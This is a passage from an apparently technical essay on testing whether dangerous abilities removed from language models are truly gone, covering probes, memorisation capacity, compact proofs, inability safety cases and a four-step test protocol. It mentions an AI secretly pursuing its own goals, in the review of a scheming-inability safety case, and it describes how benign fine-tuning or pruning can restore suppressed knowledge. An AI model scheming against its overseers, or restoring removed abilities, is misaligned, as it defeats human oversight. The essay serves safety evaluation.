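If the four cases are equally common, neither neuron alone indicates whether a molecule is toxic. A standard linear probe, which adds up weighted neuron values, would learn to give both answers a probability of one half. Its loss would be 0.69, the same as guessing. But a slightly different probe, which multiplies the two values, would be right every time, because the product is 1 for every toxic molecule and -1 for every other.

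In general, the amount of information that the activity $Z$ carries about an answer $Y$ is

$$I(Y;Z)=H(Y)-\min_q L(q)$$

Here $H(Y)$ is the loss from guessing without looking at the activity, and $L(q)$ is the average loss of probe $q$. The minimum covers every possible probe. A single probe that does no better than guessing shows only that the information is at least zero, which is true of every model. The evaluator may also have looked in the wrong layer, or used prompts that didn't activate the knowledge.

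Even a perfect search for an ability would not rule out the model quickly recovering it. In their paper on tamper resistance, Rosati and colleagues construct a model whose internal activity contains no information about the right answers, but which learns them in a single training step.

Inspection is more useful for finding out how a removal worked. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the score of a dangerous answer. A removal method could reduce that contribution to zero, or it could leave it alone and train another neuron to subtract 3. The outputs would be the same, but the second approach only suppresses the knowledge, which is still in the model. *Erase or Hide?* found that most of the methods it examined relied much more on suppression than on erasure. Suppression is a particular danger for carving, because an engineer who prunes a model after unlearning might delete the suppressing neurons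 and bring the knowledge back.

Researchers have also tried to use changes in a model's internals to predict how much removed knowledge will return. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) measured how much various removal methods had changed a model's internals on the removed subjects. Across 11 versions of the model, larger changes went with more recovery after retraining (a correlation of 0.65), so a large internal change does not guarantee that the knowledge is permanently gone. Part of the reason for the correlation may be that some versions had barely changed and so had little to recover.

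### Size as a limit

A small enough network can't contain much, whatever its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much fits in *How much do language models memorize?* by training hundreds of models, some on random strings. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The researchers calculated how many bits each model would save when used to compress the strings. The savings grew with the amount of data and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of each weight raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

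At that rate, a model with a billion parameters can hold

$$\frac{10^9\times 3.6}{8}\approx 450\ \text{million bytes}$$

or 450 megabytes. A long textbook is roughly one megabyte of plain text, so this is space for several hundred textbooks even without compression. A quarter of DeepSeek-R1, which still has about 168 billion parameters, could hold some 76 gigabytes if the same rate applied.

Other estimates are lower. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but 1 bit after seeing it 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits per parameter in an experiment with random labels. Even at that rate, a billion-parameter model could store nearly 100 megabytes.

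Capacity is therefore a real restriction only for very small models. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network needs about 2.2 million parameters to store a one-megabyte textbook word for word, and far fewer to store its essential content. The string-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues found has only nine connections, so it is too small to hold a chemistry course, but it is also too small to write a program. A size limit also applies only to the model as released, since someone who has the weights can add more.

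### Mathematical proofs

A proof could in principle cover every input, including the ones nobody thought to test. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved how accurate some tiny transformers were. Each had one layer and one attention head, and its task was to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63.

There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can check them all. This gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% over 151 trained models, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. Checking every input quickly becomes impossible for longer inputs or larger vocabularies.

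The researchers wanted shorter proofs, so they first worked out how the models did the task. The attention head gives much more weight to larger numbers and then copies the number it attends to most. Using part of this explanation, they grouped inputs together and proved an average accuracy of at least 95.3% with about 2²⁵ operations, roughly four million times fewer. Proofs that relied more heavily on the explanation took about 2²¹ operations, but the best of them guaranteed just 70.2% accuracy.

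The guarantees weaken because no explanation accounts for everything in the network. A proof has to assume that the unexplained remainder does as much harm as possible, and these assumptions build up from layer to layer. If $\varepsilon_l$ is the largest possible error after layer $l$, each layer can multiply the earlier error by up to $K$ and add a new error of up to $\delta$:

$$\varepsilon_l\le K\varepsilon_{l-1}+\delta$$

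With $K=2$, $\delta=0.01$ and no initial error, the limit after ten layers is $0.01\times(2^{10}-1)$, or about 10. This is about a thousand times the error from one layer, which is too loose to prove anything useful, even though the real error might be tiny.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses this kind of reasoning to outline how software could write such proofs. The method starts from features that an interpretability tool finds across all of a model's layers. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, it gave meaningful limits for individual feed-forward layers but not for the whole model.

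*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) uses a larger model, about the size of GPT-2 small, but proves a much narrower result about a circuit with three connections that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The proof shows that the circuit chooses correctly on 1,280 specified prompts, and that small disturbances to its final internal state don't change the choice. Somani had to rebuild parts of the model, including replacing attention heads with short programs, so the result doesn't apply to the original model. For a similar task with brackets, Somani found no exact circuit smaller than the full set of 144 heads.

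Larger proofs may become possible, especially now that AI systems can prove difficult theorems and check the proofs by computer. But a theorem needs a precise statement, and "this model has no dangerous ability" is not precise. For the largest-number task, the inputs are finite and every answer is either right or wrong. For a language model, a prover would need a formula that sorts every possible text into dangerous or harmless, but a text's danger often depends on what the reader already knows and can do with it.

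The prompts are also too numerous to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token prompts. Showing that a model is harmless on average would not be enough, because it could be harmless on almost all prompts and still help someone who finds an exception. The theorem would also need assumptions about whether the user may supply documents, connect tools or retrain the model.

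Some narrower properties are much easier to state. A developer could guarantee that a carved model outputs only valid Python by rejecting everything else, but a valid Python program can contain any text in its comments.

### A safety case from inability

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes the argument that a system can't cause the harm (an inability argument) from arguments that it could, but safeguards prevent it or the system can be trusted not to. Carving out a narrow subnetwork is an attempt to make the inability argument true.

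The safety argument for a carved model might be that a certain harm requires a certain ability, that the model lacks this ability, and that people with access to the model can't easily restore the ability or supply what is missing. Repeated sampling supports the claim that the ability is absent in ordinary use, and retraining against a control supports the claim that it is hard to restore. Inspection can refute the argument by revealing that knowledge has survived, but finding none is only weak evidence that the ability is absent. Capacity limits and proofs currently help only with very small models or very narrow claims.

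*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of the strongest kind of inability claim, that a system can't cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it. No retraining test could support this claim for a language model, since enough training can teach it almost anything. A more defensible claim would state how much training it takes to restore the ability, for example at least 80% of the data needed to teach it to a new model. The paper also lists refusal training as a way to support inability claims, but refusal is weak evidence of inability when fine-tuning can remove it.

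The first step, the claim that the harm requires the ability, should be checked as carefully as the tests. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, because this would take both exceptional stealth and awareness of its own situation. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six outside reviewers praised the argument's clarity but found no definition of severe harm, and couldn't tell whether the claim covered the model alone or also its tools and memory.

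Code can cause severe harm without stealth. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. A model that could only write Python could make a similar mistake. Its lack of chemistry knowledge might support a claim about chemical weapons, but not a general claim that the model is safe.

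### A test protocol

Before testing, the developer should write down which domain the model keeps, which harms the claim covers, and who will have access to the weights. The following tests would check whether a carved Python model is as narrow as claimed.

1. **Unlisted domains.** People who didn't carve the model draw subjects at random from a broad catalogue and keep the selection secret. They add the dangerous subjects that matter most, since a random draw could miss them. They ask about each subject in several formats, and some questions include all the necessary facts, to separate missing knowledge from missing reasoning. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", recommends a similar test for skills that a model could have derived from the removed material.

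2. **Repeated sampling.** The evaluators make a few attempts at every task and many more at the tasks that matter most. A clean record after ten attempts allows a success rate of up to 26%, so it is only a first screening. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) proposes using the early results to predict which apparently clean prompts are most likely to hide failures. That could save a lot of sampling, but the most dangerous subjects should get thousands of attempts whatever the prediction.

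3. **Retraining against a control.** The evaluators retrain the carved model and a never-trained control of the same size, using several training settings and reporting the carved model's fastest recovery. They test both on facts that were not in the retraining data and include an invented subject to measure general learning speed. For the most hazardous subjects, a harmless neighbouring one can stand in, so that the test doesn't itself produce a dangerous model.

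4. **A fresh test after every update.** Recovery training, fine-tuning and later corrections can all change what the model can do, even if the new data looks harmless. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that models tended to recover forgotten material after training on separate, benign data. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026), training on ordinary Wikipedia text was enough to return several unlearned models to their original scores on hazardous biology.

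The control is likely to be the most expensive part. A developer could reduce the cost by running the whole comparison on several smaller models and extrapolating, as Marosi and Antal did to predict how long a removal would last. The developer would need to check the prediction on at least one model near the size of the released one.

A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can repeat the tests after each update and withdraw a version that fails. It could also remove the ability again, and *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* suggests that this can take little compute. Once the weights are public, other people can update the model without running the tests.
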